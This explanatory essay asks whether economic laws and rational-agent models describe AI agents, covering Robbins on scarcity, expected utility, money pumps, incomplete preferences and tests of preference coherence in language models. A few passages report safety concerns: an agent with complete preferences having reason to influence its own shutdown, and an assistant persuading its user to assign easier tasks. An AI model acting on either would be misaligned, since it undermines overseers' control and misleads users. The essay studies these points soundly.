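# Do economic laws and rational-agent models describe advanced AI agents, and does trade among AI systems require scarcity?

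## What do economists mean by a rational agent, scarcity and an economic law?

Economics is the study of how people and organisations use limited means to pursue their goals, and of the prices, trades and patterns of production that result. Much of its theory starts from a simple model of an agent, anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. The agent ranks the possible outcomes and picks the best one within its means. Economists developed this model to describe shoppers, workers and firms, but very little in it is specific to humans. Some economists and computer scientists have therefore asked whether it also describes AI agents, software systems that pursue goals with some independence. In *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) described AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the idealised agent of economic theory. They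 suggested that economists' theories of how to design rules and incentives may suit artificial agents better than they suit people.

Suppose two AI agents share a data centre for a day and a night. One forecasts storms for a shipping company and the other checks mathematical proofs for a university. The company and the university are the agents' principals, meaning the parties they act for. Each principal has paid for 50 chip-hours by day and 50 by night, where a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. The forecasting agent makes three forecasts per chip-hour at night, when fresh satellite data come in, but only one by day. The proof agent checks two proofs per chip-hour by day, when mathematicians are awake to answer its queries, but only one at night.

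### Preferences and utility

An agent's preferences are its ranking of outcomes. Software that prefers 200 forecasts to 150 ranks them in that order and acts on the ranking, but it need not feel anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics* (2003) gives two conditions that economists usually place on such a ranking. It should be complete, meaning that the agent ranks one of any two outcomes above the other or counts them as equal. It should also be transitive, meaning that an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.

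When preferences meet these conditions (with a technical addition for infinite sets of options), they can be represented by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. Nineteenth-century economists such as William Stanley Jevons thought of utility as happiness. Later economists used it only to rank outcomes, so only the order of the numbers matters now. For example, 200 forecasts can score 200 or 40,000, as long as 201 forecasts score higher.

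The spacing of the utility numbers matters when outcomes are uncertain. The standard rule is then to maximise expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the forecasting agent can have either 60 guaranteed night chip-hours, worth 180 forecasts, or 100 night chip-hours with a 30% risk of losing them all to a power cut. If its utility is the number of forecasts, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 × 300 = 210, against 180 for the safe option, so the agent gambles. If its utility is the square root of that number, which ranks certain outcomes in the same order, the safe option scores about 13.4 and the gamble about 12.1, so the agent takes the safe option.

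Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes expected utility as the common foundation of mainstream economics and modern AI. In AI systems, a reward function, or a loss function that training is designed to minimize, serves as the utility function. Engineers set up the problem this way, but that doesn't establish how the finished system behaves.

### Homo economicus

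*Homo economicus* has consistent preferences and picks the best option it can afford. The definition doesn't require it to be selfish. Lionel Robbins (1932) wrote in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* that the agents in economic theory could be egoists, altruists, ascetics or sensualists, and were most likely a mixture. He gave the example of a trustee, who haggles for the best terms because the money belongs to somebody else. An AI agent buying chip time for its principal is in much the same position.

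The goals need not be material either. Robbins imagined a preacher like Savonarola converting a pleasure-seeking community to austerity. Demand changes, so the rent of vineyards falls and the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches rises. Economists can analyze these changes with the same method they used before the conversion.

Robbins wrote about human behaviour throughout, so the text is less clear about whether the goals need to be human. But his reasoning leaves room for other agents, because it doesn't depend on what sort of thing does the valuing. He took valuations as given and left their origins to psychologists, and he held that behaviour can have the form of choice whether or not anyone deliberates.

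Working economists often assume more than this thin definition. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill tied economics to the pursuit of wealth, checked mainly by dislike of work and a taste for present luxuries. Modern economists still mostly assume that agents want wealth and larger bundles of goods, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A result that depends on agents always wanting more goods may fail for an AI agent that checks proofs, if its principal wants forty proofs checked and nothing else. So a claim that economics applies to any intelligence is hard to judge until its author specifies which version of *homo economicus* it concerns.

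### Budgets, prices and trade

An agent's options depend first on its endowment, which is what it holds before any exchange. Each agent in the data centre starts with 50 day and 50 night chip-hours. Without trade, the forecasting agent makes 200 forecasts (50 by day and 150 by night) and the proof agent checks 150 proofs (100 by day and 50 by night).

The two agents then swap chip-hours one for one, so that the forecasting agent holds all the night hours and the proof agent holds all the day hours. With the same total number of chips, the forecasting agent now makes 300 forecasts and the proof agent checks 200 proofs. The extra 100 forecasts and 50 proofs are the gains from trade, the amount by which an exchange leaves the parties better off, each by its own goals. We can identify these gains without deciding how many proofs a forecast is worth.

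A price is the rate at which one thing exchanges for another, whether or not money is involved. Here the price of a night chip-hour is the number of day chip-hours an agent gives for it. An agent's budget is the range of combinations it can get by trading its endowment at given prices. At a price of one, each agent can end up with any mix that adds up to 100 chip-hours.

Prices also show opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative an agent gives up when it uses a resource. If the proof agent uses a night chip-hour itself, it checks one proof. It could have traded that chip-hour for a day chip-hour and checked two, so the opportunity cost of the one proof is two proofs.

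A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which the amounts agents want to buy equal the amounts others want to sell. At a price of two day chip-hours per night chip-hour, the forecasting agent can buy only 25 night chip-hours with its 50 day ones, while the proof agent offers all 50 of its night chip-hours. At a price of 0.8, the forecasting agent wants 62.5 night chip-hours, but the proof agent still offers 50. At a price of one, the forecasting agent wants 50 and the proof agent offers 50, so this is an equilibrium price.

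In the model, no trader can change the price alone. This assumption fits a data centre with thousands of agents of both types. If there were only two agents, any price between 0.5 and 3 would leave both better off than no trade, and they would have to bargain over the price.

### Scarcity and material scarcity

Robbins is remembered mainly for defining economics as the study of "human behaviour as a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Howson (2020), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance*, reports that this is commonly considered the definition economists still use most widely. Robbins proposed it to replace an older definition of economics as the study of the causes of material welfare. He thought the older definition failed on ordinary cases, such as the wages of an orchestra, which the theory of wages covers even though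 the players produce nothing material. Robinson Crusoe talking to his parrot on the island may be outside economics, but if he returns home and performs the conversation on stage for a living, it has a price.

In Robbins's account, an agent has to economise when it has several ends, too little time and means to meet them all, and more than one possible use for those means. If it can meet all its ends, a condition Robbins called nirvana, it has no need to economise, however many ends it has. It also has no choice to make if its means are scarce but have only one use. Robbins's example was the manna that fell from heaven, if its recipients could neither trade it nor save it for later.

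Scarcity in this sense means that not every want can be met at once, so getting one thing means giving up another. In everyday use, the word usually means too little of some physical resource, such as energy or chips, which is better called "material scarcity". Either can occur without the other. Even if the data centre's operator installs enough chips for both agents to run every job they have, the proof agent may still depend on the one mathematician who can settle a difficult step. If she spends an hour on one proof, she can't spend it on another. Robbins likewise pointed out that our own time and the services of others limit us as much as materials do.

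A good can also be rare without being scarce in Robbins's sense. A warehouse may hold only a handful of some obsolete chip, but the chip is not scarce if no agent has a use for it. Robbins took an example from Winston Churchill's account of the British munitions industry on 11 November 1918. The guns and lathes were wealth at 10.55 that morning but an embarrassment ten minutes later, after the Armistice, because the ends they served had changed, although the equipment was physically the same.

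Later economists altered Robbins's definition by adding the word "unlimited". Schmidt's *The scarcity definition of economics revisited* contrasts his wording with newer versions that use the phrase "scarce resources and unlimited human wants". Robbins required only that wants exceed the available means. He could imagine creatures with wants so modest that every good would be free to them, as air usually is to us, and he called scarcity an "empirical accident", though he expected it to last.

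Robbins's older wording is more useful for AI agents. Some of them may have satiable goals, meaning goals that a limited amount of resources can meet in full. Under the newer wording, such an agent seems to fall outside economics. Under Robbins's, whether it does depends on whether the agent has enough resources, which can be checked. Whether agents that have enough would still trade is a separate question, because exchange has its own conditions.

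### What an economic law assumes

Robbins held that economic laws describe "inevitable implications". Given certain facts, certain consequences follow, much as in mathematics or mechanics, but the laws do not supply the facts. He illustrated the difference with an invented researcher, Blank, who finds that in 1907–08 a 1% change in the price of herring changed demand by 1.3%. Robbins regarded such a figure as history, because a new fashion, a change in religious belief or a cheaper fish could alter it the next year. By the same reasoning, a measurement of how one AI model responded to one price rise is a fact about that model in that setting, not a law about artificial agents.

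He also presented economic theory as a chain of deductions from scarcity, but his derivations use further assumptions, and these are the ones an artificial agent might not meet. It helps to sort the laws by how much they assume.

Some economic laws follow from constraints alone. If a chip spends an hour running a forecast, it cannot use that hour to check a proof, so every use of the hour displaces another. This is true whether an agent plans carefully or picks its jobs by tossing a coin. Only the value of the displaced job depends on anyone's preferences.

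Equilibrium results also need assumptions about choice. Robbins's example was the rule that a price ceiling below the market price creates a shortage. If the data centre's operator caps the price of a night chip-hour at 0.8, the forecasting agent seeks 62.5 chip-hours, the proof agent offers 50, and the shortage is 12.5. The shortage arises because the forecasting agent tries to buy as many forecasts as its budget allows. If it bought a fixed 50 chip-hours out of habit, there would be no shortage.

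Robbins insisted that economics "relies upon no assumption that individuals act rationally". By rational he meant choosing among compatible aims in full awareness of what one gives up. His theory of price still has a weaker requirement, that every agent have a scale of valuation, an order in which it ranks the possible uses of its goods. Only tests can establish whether AI models meet that requirement.

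Laws about exchange also need institutions. In Robbins's illustration, Primus is allowed to get corn from Secundus by offering him wine, but not by killing him. Robbins thought every market price depended on a starting distribution of property and a legal order that rules out some ways of changing it. The same is true in the data centre, where fifty chip-hours are an endowment only as long as the scheduling software rejects jobs that arrive with stolen credentials. Because day comes before night, the forecasting agent hands over its day chip-hours first, and it loses by the deal if the proof agent then keeps the night ones. Producing the 300 forecasts and 200 proofs therefore requires a person or mechanism that makes the proof agent deliver.

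Economic laws are conditional, so a failed prediction does not necessarily refute them. In Robbins's example, a tariff that should raise a price fails to do so because production has meanwhile become cheaper. This defence is logically sound, but it leaves open whether a law's conditions hold in a given case. Deduction cannot establish that a particular agent ranks its options consistently or that a particular agreement will hold.

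Most of the important questions about AI agents are still open. Do design and training push software towards consistent preferences, and do current models have them? If not, which economic laws still hold? Would AI systems that had all the material goods they needed still have something to exchange, and what rules could they use to divide compute and energy when these run short? Do agents whose goals seem bizarre to us have any reason to bargain, and when would a strong one do better to take what it wants?

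## Why would an artificial agent behave like homo economicus?

The theoretical case starts from the fact that an agent with limited time and materials has to choose how to use them. If its choices conflict, it wastes some of what it has. Several writers have concluded that any sufficiently capable agent will end up close to *homo economicus*, whoever built it and whatever its goals. That conclusion is much less certain than the premise that limited resources force an agent to choose.

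### Limits on every problem-solver

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky argued that all problem-solvers face the same constraints, "limitations on space, time, and materials". He was asking whether people could talk to extraterrestrials, and he defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems, such as how to build a spaceship. Because a mind's power depends on how well it manages its resources, he expected any evolving intelligence to develop ideas about objects, causes and goals, and to come across arithmetic and economics. An AI system faces the same constraints because its chip time, memory and energy are limited.

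To explain why very different minds would arrive at the same ideas, Minsky drew on an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They listed the simplest possible Turing machines, idealised computers that each follow a short set of rules, and looked at what the first few thousand did. Most stopped, erased their input or got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all performed a form of counting, repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one. Minsky inferred that any search that begins with simple processes will find counting long before it finds a rival to it.

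He worked out only the case of arithmetic. He suspected that ideas about objects, causes and goals were similar, but called his own arguments "very weak". He also allowed that they might hold only for the early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control over the physical world. He thought we might not understand what a more advanced mind considers important, but that its methods of keeping account of space and time might remain as a sort of universal currency.

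This is good support for the claim that AI agents will have budgets, but much weaker support for the claim that they will behave like *homo economicus*. An agent could track its chip-hours perfectly and still choose at random how to use them.

### The axioms of expected utility

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly how consistent an agent must be to count as maximising expected utility. Their theorem is about preferences over lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Two of its four conditions, or axioms, are completeness and transitivity, extended from outcomes to lotteries.

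Independence is the condition that a preference between two outcomes doesn't change when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. Suppose the proof agent in the data centre prefers a day chip-hour to a night one. It should also prefer a coin toss that gives it a day chip-hour on heads to one that gives it a night chip-hour on heads, if it gets nothing on tails either way.

Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that they outweigh everything else, however unlikely they are. Suppose the forecasting agent prefers 101 forecasts to 100, and 100 forecasts to a fire that destroys the data centre. Under continuity, the agent would accept a small enough risk of fire to get one more forecast, but would refuse a large enough risk.

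A utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as the agent does exists if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms. An observer can find this function by offering the agent gambles. The observer assigns a utility of 0 to no forecasts and 1 to 300 forecasts, then asks what chance of getting 300, with none otherwise, the agent considers as good as getting 180 for certain. If the answer is 60%, the utility of 180 forecasts is 0.6, so the agent values forecasts in proportion to their number. If the answer is about 77%, the agent is more cautious, and its utility fits the square root of the number.

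The theorem gives an agent no reason to satisfy the axioms. The usual reason is that breaking them can cost money.

### Money pumps

Suppose an agent can run its job in the morning, afternoon or evening, and it prefers morning to afternoon, afternoon to evening, and evening to morning. It holds the morning slot. A trader offers to swap it for the evening slot for a $1 fee. The agent prefers evening to morning, so it accepts if it cares enough about the difference. The trader then charges $1 to swap evening for afternoon, and another $1 to swap afternoon for morning. The agent now has its original slot back but is $3 poorer, and it loses another $3 each time the cycle repeats. Philosophers call such an agent a money pump.

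An agent that knows the trader's whole plan can escape this version, as the philosopher Johan Gustafsson explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). The agent reasons backwards from the last offer. It knows that if it holds the afternoon slot, it will pay to get the morning slot back. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave it with the morning slot and less money. It prefers the evening slot to that outcome, so it stops after the first swap.

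Gustafsson then gives a version that works even against an agent with foresight. The trader first offers to go away for $1. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer a free swap of the morning slot for the afternoon slot. If the agent refuses that too, the trader will offer a free swap for the evening slot. The agent can work out that it would accept the evening slot at the last step, so at the middle step it would choose the afternoon over the evening. Its first choice is therefore between paying $1 to keep the morning slot and ending up with the afternoon slot. It pays the $1 to keep a slot it already had, although it knew every offer in advance. With a longer series of offers, Gustafsson's agent pays more than $1,000,000.

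Gustafsson's book has money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. But these arguments are about what rationality requires. Gustafsson says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects, and it doesn't matter to him whether anyone ever meets a trader who would exploit them. A prediction that AI agents will satisfy these conditions would also have to identify a process that finds and removes violations.

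### Self-improving systems

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-improving systems will be driven to represent their goals as utility functions and to approximate rational economic behaviour. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it.

*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published version of the conference talk on the paper, gives the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. The agent drives round in circles, using up its time and energy on travel even with no trader involved.

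Faults like this can arise even when every part of a system is consistent. Suppose an AI system decides by majority vote among three models. One ranks the slots A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three models then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Omohundro likewise thought that irrationality in a whole system often comes from conflict between rational parts.

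He described two outside pressures against such faults. In markets, other agents profit by finding and exploiting irrational behaviour. In evolution, competing species do much the same. But both pressures act only on faults that competitors are currently exploiting. A system that can examine and rewrite its own code could look for every possible fault in advance, and it would have an incentive to remove them all "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". In the limit, it would behave as a rational economic agent.

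Omohundro expected AI systems of any design, from neural networks to theorem provers, to behave like homo economicus. He also expected them to write their goals down clearly, because a vague goal is easier to corrupt. For example, a book-loving agent that acquired the goal of burning books would then work against what it values now.

The argument identifies a motive for AI agents to become consistent, but it doesn't establish how consistent they will become, and the condition about expense matters a great deal.

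### Machina economicus

Parkes and Wellman relied on designers rather than self-repair. They expected the new kind of agent, which they called *machina economicus*, to fit economists' idealised assumptions better than people do. They based their suggestion about rules and incentives on this expectation, because rules and incentives work as designed only if participants find the choice that is best for them.

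For example, suppose the highest bidder in an auction for a night chip-hour wins but pays the second-highest bid. An agent that values the chip-hour at $5 can do no better than bid $5. If its strongest rival bids $4, it wins and pays $4 whether it bids $5 or $8. If the rival bids $6, bidding $8 would win the chip-hour, but the agent would pay $6 and lose $1. The rule encourages honest bids because an agent's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it does. A designer can be more confident that software will act on this reasoning than that people will.

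In the Harvard SEAS interview *The unintended consequences of rationality*, Parkes gave the working example of internet advertising, where software agents trade through systems in which advertisers reveal their budgets and goals. He said that human societies have few such mechanisms and that AI systems may have more.

Parkes and Wellman asked what follows if AI research succeeds in building rational agents, or comes close enough for the description to be useful. Parkes did not expect AI agents to be fully rational.

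### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), disputed the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid losses. Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems", which are meant to prove that an agent will follow dominated strategies unless it acts as an expected-utility maximiser. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

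Thornley examined the theorems these writers cite and found that none of them proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose probabilities break certain rules will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict the agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but one of its premises is that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley also traced the claim to an earlier paper by Omohundro, from 2007, and says that paper overlooked completeness and continuity.

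Completeness is the axiom most in doubt. An agent violates it by having a preferential gap between two options, which means that it has no preference between them but doesn't consider them equal either. A small improvement to one option can distinguish a gap from indifference. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever one gains a dollar. An agent with a gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

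An agent with a gap in its preferences might seem easy to exploit with a money pump. Suppose it holds the egg and a dollar, and a trader offers the album in exchange for both. The agent has no preference between the two options, so it may accept. The trader then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album, and the agent may accept again for the same reason. If it accepts both trades, it has lost a dollar for nothing.

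Thornley answers that the agent can adopt a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can reason backwards. The policy also protects the agent from every money pump for completeness.

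Gustafsson replies that a rational choice depends only on the options still open. Once the agent holds the album, it can no longer get the egg with the dollar, so having refused that offer earlier is no reason to refuse the egg alone. Using this principle and several others, he constructs a series of offers in which an agent with a gap in its preferences pays at the first step for something it could have kept for free.

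Whether rationality requires completeness is still disputed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, side with Thornley and report that many decision theorists don't require it. But for predicting AI agents, Thornley has less to prove than Gustafsson. He only has to show that an agent with gaps in its preferences could avoid being exploited, and a trading agent could do this by keeping a log of the offers it has refused. To restore the prediction that agents will have complete preferences, someone would have to show that training or self-repair makes agents ignore the log.

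In the comments on Thornley's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that at least one coherence theorem exists. He proved that if an agent can put a price on every possible switch, and no sequence of switches extracts money from it, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it doesn't establish expected-utility maximisation. Shah had also noted that an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences. In the end they mostly agreed that money pumps are a good argument against cyclic preferences but not against incomplete ones.

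Gaps in an agent's preferences may matter less in practice than in theory. *Why Not Subagents* argues that an agent that avoids dominated strategies will end up maximising a utility function. Thornley replied that the essay considers only one decision rule for agents with gaps. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, then proposed a formal rule intended to keep such agents from accepting sure losses or passing up sure gains. A commenter on Petersen's essay worried that an agent following this rule would choose between its incomparable plans when switched on, and then act as though its preferences were complete. If so, its behaviour would be hard to distinguish from that of *homo economicus*.

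Some designers want agents that break the axioms. An agent with complete preferences compares being shut down with continuing to run, and unless it values them exactly equally, it has some reason to influence which one happens. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar problem in which an assistant that cares about its reward across all the tasks it might receive gains by persuading its user to give it easier ones. Following later work by Thornley, they suggest that an agent should have complete preferences within each task but incomplete preferences between tasks. They add that nobody yet knows how to build such an agent at scale.

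*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving up continuity instead. An instruction to shut down would take absolute priority over the agent's other tasks, so no number of extra forecasts could justify ignoring it. If developers adopt proposals like these, some AI agents will depart from expected-utility theory by design.

### Limits on computation

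Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, argued in the 1950s that people can't do the calculations that *homo economicus* needs. Instead, they look for an option that is good enough and then stop. He called this satisficing. His wider idea, that agents choose with limited information and limited ability to calculate, is known as bounded rationality.

The economist Joshua Gans, in *Of Homo Economicus and Superintelligence*, thinks this old criticism loses its force when the agents are superintelligent. He thinks economic theorists have in effect been studying superintelligent agents for more than a century. Yet he also assumes that even superintelligences have limited mental abilities.

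Those limits can be severe. Suppose the forecasting agent has to decide which of 50 equally long jobs to run. If the value of each job is independent of the others, it can start with the most valuable and work down the list. If the value of each job depends on which others it runs, it may have to compare about a quadrillion possible selections, and every further job doubles the number. Clever methods can often avoid checking them all, but for some utility functions no known method stays practical as the list grows, and faster chips help only a little.

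Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Modibo Camara showing that, for certain simple classes of utility function, an agent can compute within a reasonable time choices that obey the axioms. For a large class of others it can't, so it must either aim for roughly optimal choices that sometimes break the axioms or obey the axioms and give up on being even roughly optimal. A self-improving system in that position may achieve its goals better by leaving some inconsistencies in place. Omohundro's condition about expense would then exempt it from becoming *homo economicus*.

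Perfect rationality is even harder to achieve when an agent has to predict other agents. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Economists often assume that rational players reach one, but finding one is intractable for most games, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out. Parkes told Harvard SEAS that researchers had effectively solved a two-player version of one form of poker after decades of work. He thought perfect rationality would almost surely never be achievable in many complex real-world settings. Greater intelligence doesn't simply remove this problem, because an agent's rivals may be getting more intelligent too.

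One reply is that an agent can be consistent without storing all its preferences. Gustafsson compares a complete set of preferences to a calculator, which doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers but has a small procedure for working out any sum. This answers the worry about memory but not the one about time, because in Camara's hard cases the procedure would take too long.

A more useful reply is to account for the time and computation that thinking takes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend what psychologists call resource rationality, which treats an agent as making good use of limited computation. A habit, for example, can be a sensible way to avoid planning. This returns to Minsky's argument, because time spent deciding is itself a scarce resource. It also implies that an agent's careful choices are better evidence of its goals than its quick ones. But economists would then have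 to know how much time and computation each kind of thinking takes the agent, which the standard theory never required. Parkes made the related point that *machina economicus* may need its own economic theories.

### Utility functions that fit anything

Expected-utility theory can also be too easy to satisfy. Suppose a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that a utility function that values apples more than oranges could explain this, but so could one that gives a value of one to exactly this sequence of purchases. The second kind of function could also explain the agent that paid $30 to go round in circles, or one that does nothing at all. So we can't predict anything an AI agent will do if all we know is that it maximises some utility function.

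The trick also threatens the money-pump argument. If the agent values having made those particular swaps, it hasn't wasted its $30. Gustafsson blocks this by treating two outcomes as distinct only if a rational agent may prefer one to the other. He argues that it is irrational to care whether one could have kept the same thing for free.

An economist who wants to predict behaviour can instead decide in advance what the utility depends on. If the forecasting agent cares only about the number of forecasts, it should trade at most three daytime chip-hours for one at night. If it trades four, the hypothesis is wrong. This makes the theory testable, but most of its content comes from the added assumption about the agent's goal.

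This assumption is sometimes easier to justify for AI agents than for people, because a principal may have written down the agent's goal. The written goal is still only a hypothesis about what the agent will pursue. Knowing how developers built and trained the agent can support that hypothesis, but consistent behavior alone cannot.

### What training rewards

Developers usually train an AI model by scoring its performance on a set of tasks and adjusting it to score higher. Inconsistent choices lower the score only when one of those tasks exposes them. Suppose a model learns to forecast storms in one set of exercises and to check proofs in another. It may never have to choose between the two during training, so training may not determine how many proofs it would leave unchecked to make one forecast. If someone later gives it both jobs and too few chips to finish them, its choices may follow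 no stable ranking.

Omohundro would expect markets to correct this. When agents spend their principals' money, a money pump costs those principals money, so the developer has a reason to train the fault away. Longer and more varied tasks would also expose more conflicts between goals. This reply seems right where agents trade often and their principals can see the losses.

The pressure is weaker elsewhere. By Omohundro's own account, markets act only on faults that somebody is exploiting. Competition can even protect agents whose preferences depart from expected-utility theory, according to work by David Laibson and Leeat Yariv that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite. Suppose several traders can offer the agent with the cyclic preferences the same swap. Each has a reason to undercut the others, which could push the fee well below $1, so the agent would lose much less on each round.

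Buyers may not want consistency across every situation either. A shipping company needs its forecasting agent to make sensible trade-offs between storms, deadlines and chip-hours, but has little reason to pay for an agent that also ranks storm forecasts against poetry consistently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that economic incentives might favour limited AI services over agents that pursue goals across all contexts. We should therefore expect consistency to be uneven. An agent might bargain shrewdly over chip time, where mistakes cost it money, but reverse a choice between forecasts and proofs when somebody rewords the question. Researchers can test for such reversals in current language models.

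## Do current AI models make consistent economic choices?

Since 2023, researchers have given language models thousands of choices and checked whether their answers are consistent. The models are very consistent when the options are simple and one is clearly better, but much less so when two options are close in value or when the wording or order of the options changes.

### Inferring preferences from purchases

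Economists can't observe an agent's utility function, so they infer its preferences from what it buys at different prices, a method called revealed preference. If an agent buys one bundle of goods when it could have bought another for less, it presumably prefers the one it bought.

Suppose an agent has $100 a week to spend on chip-hours. In the first week, a chip-hour costs $1 by day and $2 by night, and the agent buys 20 by day and 40 by night. In the second week the prices swap, and it buys 40 by day and 20 by night. In each week, the agent could have bought the other week's bundle for $80 and had $20 left for more chip-hours. If more chip-hours are always better, no utility function can explain both purchases.

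The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions like this one, including those that run through a chain of several purchases. If a chain of purchases reveals that an agent likes bundle A at least as much as bundle B, then when the agent bought B, A must have cost at least the agent's full budget (Andrews, 2026, *Revealed Rationality*).

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains all of them. An agent that passes therefore can't fail any other test of utility maximisation on the same data. The test can rule out some purchases because it assumes that utility depends only on the amounts of each good and that more is better. Without the second assumption, indifference to everything would explain any set of purchases. For the same reason, the test is of little use for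 judging an agent with a satiable goal that it has already met.

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), by Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, notes that detailed records of one person's choices nearly always contain some violations. Economists therefore measure how close an agent comes to passing with the critical cost-efficiency index (CCEI), which runs from 0 to 1. It is the largest fraction to which they can shrink every budget so that the contradictions disappear. In the example the index is 0.8, because either rejected bundle would have used up a budget of $80. Removing one of the conflicting preferences is enough to remove a contradiction, so if the first bundle had cost $95 in the second week, the index would be 0.95.

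The first prominent test of a language model along these lines was *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (2023) by Chen, Liu and colleagues. They asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to divide budgets in four tasks, which covered risk, time, sharing with others and food. Andrews reports that the model's average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people score in comparable experiments.

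That result is less impressive than it looks because each task had only two goods and fairly few budgets, which left few chances for a contradiction. An agent that always spent half its money on each good would score a perfect 1 without comparing the options. Andrews also cites a 2025 experiment by Wen in which giving a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP.

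### Ranking five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders and pooling the answers.

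The researchers then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Because a model doesn't always answer the same question in the same way, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The predicted probability that a model picks outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, if x has an average utility of 1, y has an average utility of 0 and each has a variance of one half, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

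The fitted functions predicted answers the researchers had held back, and did so more accurately for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles at their expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

They also offered models $1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, as people's tend to, whereas standard theory uses a constant discount rate. A hyperbolic discounter can reverse its plans merely because time passes. For example, an agent might divide the value of a sum by 1 plus a tenth of the delay in months. It would take $1,000 today over $1,100 in two months, because the later sum is worth only about $917 to it now. But it would also plan to take $1,100 in 14 months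 over $1,000 in 12, since these are worth about $458 and $455. After 12 months, it would face the first choice again and take the $1,000 instead.

### Ladders of better options

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argued in *Incoherent Values?* that it is better to test whether a model's preferences carry over when someone improves one of the options than to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer a better version of A to B.

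They took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write three worse and three better versions of each by changing a single property. Each outcome and its variants formed a seven-step ladder, which might run from a poor generator to an excellent one. They kept the 100 ladders that another model, GPT-5.5, reliably put in the intended order.

They then compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, asking each question 20 times, ten with the options in each order. A consistent model should choose a better step over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a worse one. If the rates from bottom to top are 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%, the model passes. If the fifth rate is 48% instead, it fails, because that is lower than the fourth. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model faced 3,000 of these tests. The table shows the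 percentage of tests that several models passed with and without reasoning, which is text a model writes to work through a question before answering.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

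Scores did not rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4-Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small and much older model from Meta, scored 60.0% without reasoning. But the evidence is limited, because Ajayi and colleagues tested several sizes of only one family, GPT-5.4. They also note that developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

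The models ranked the steps correctly when they compared them directly. GPT-5.4 with reasoning picked the better of two steps on the same ladder 99.4% of the time. Its choices contradicted that order only when it compared the steps with something else.

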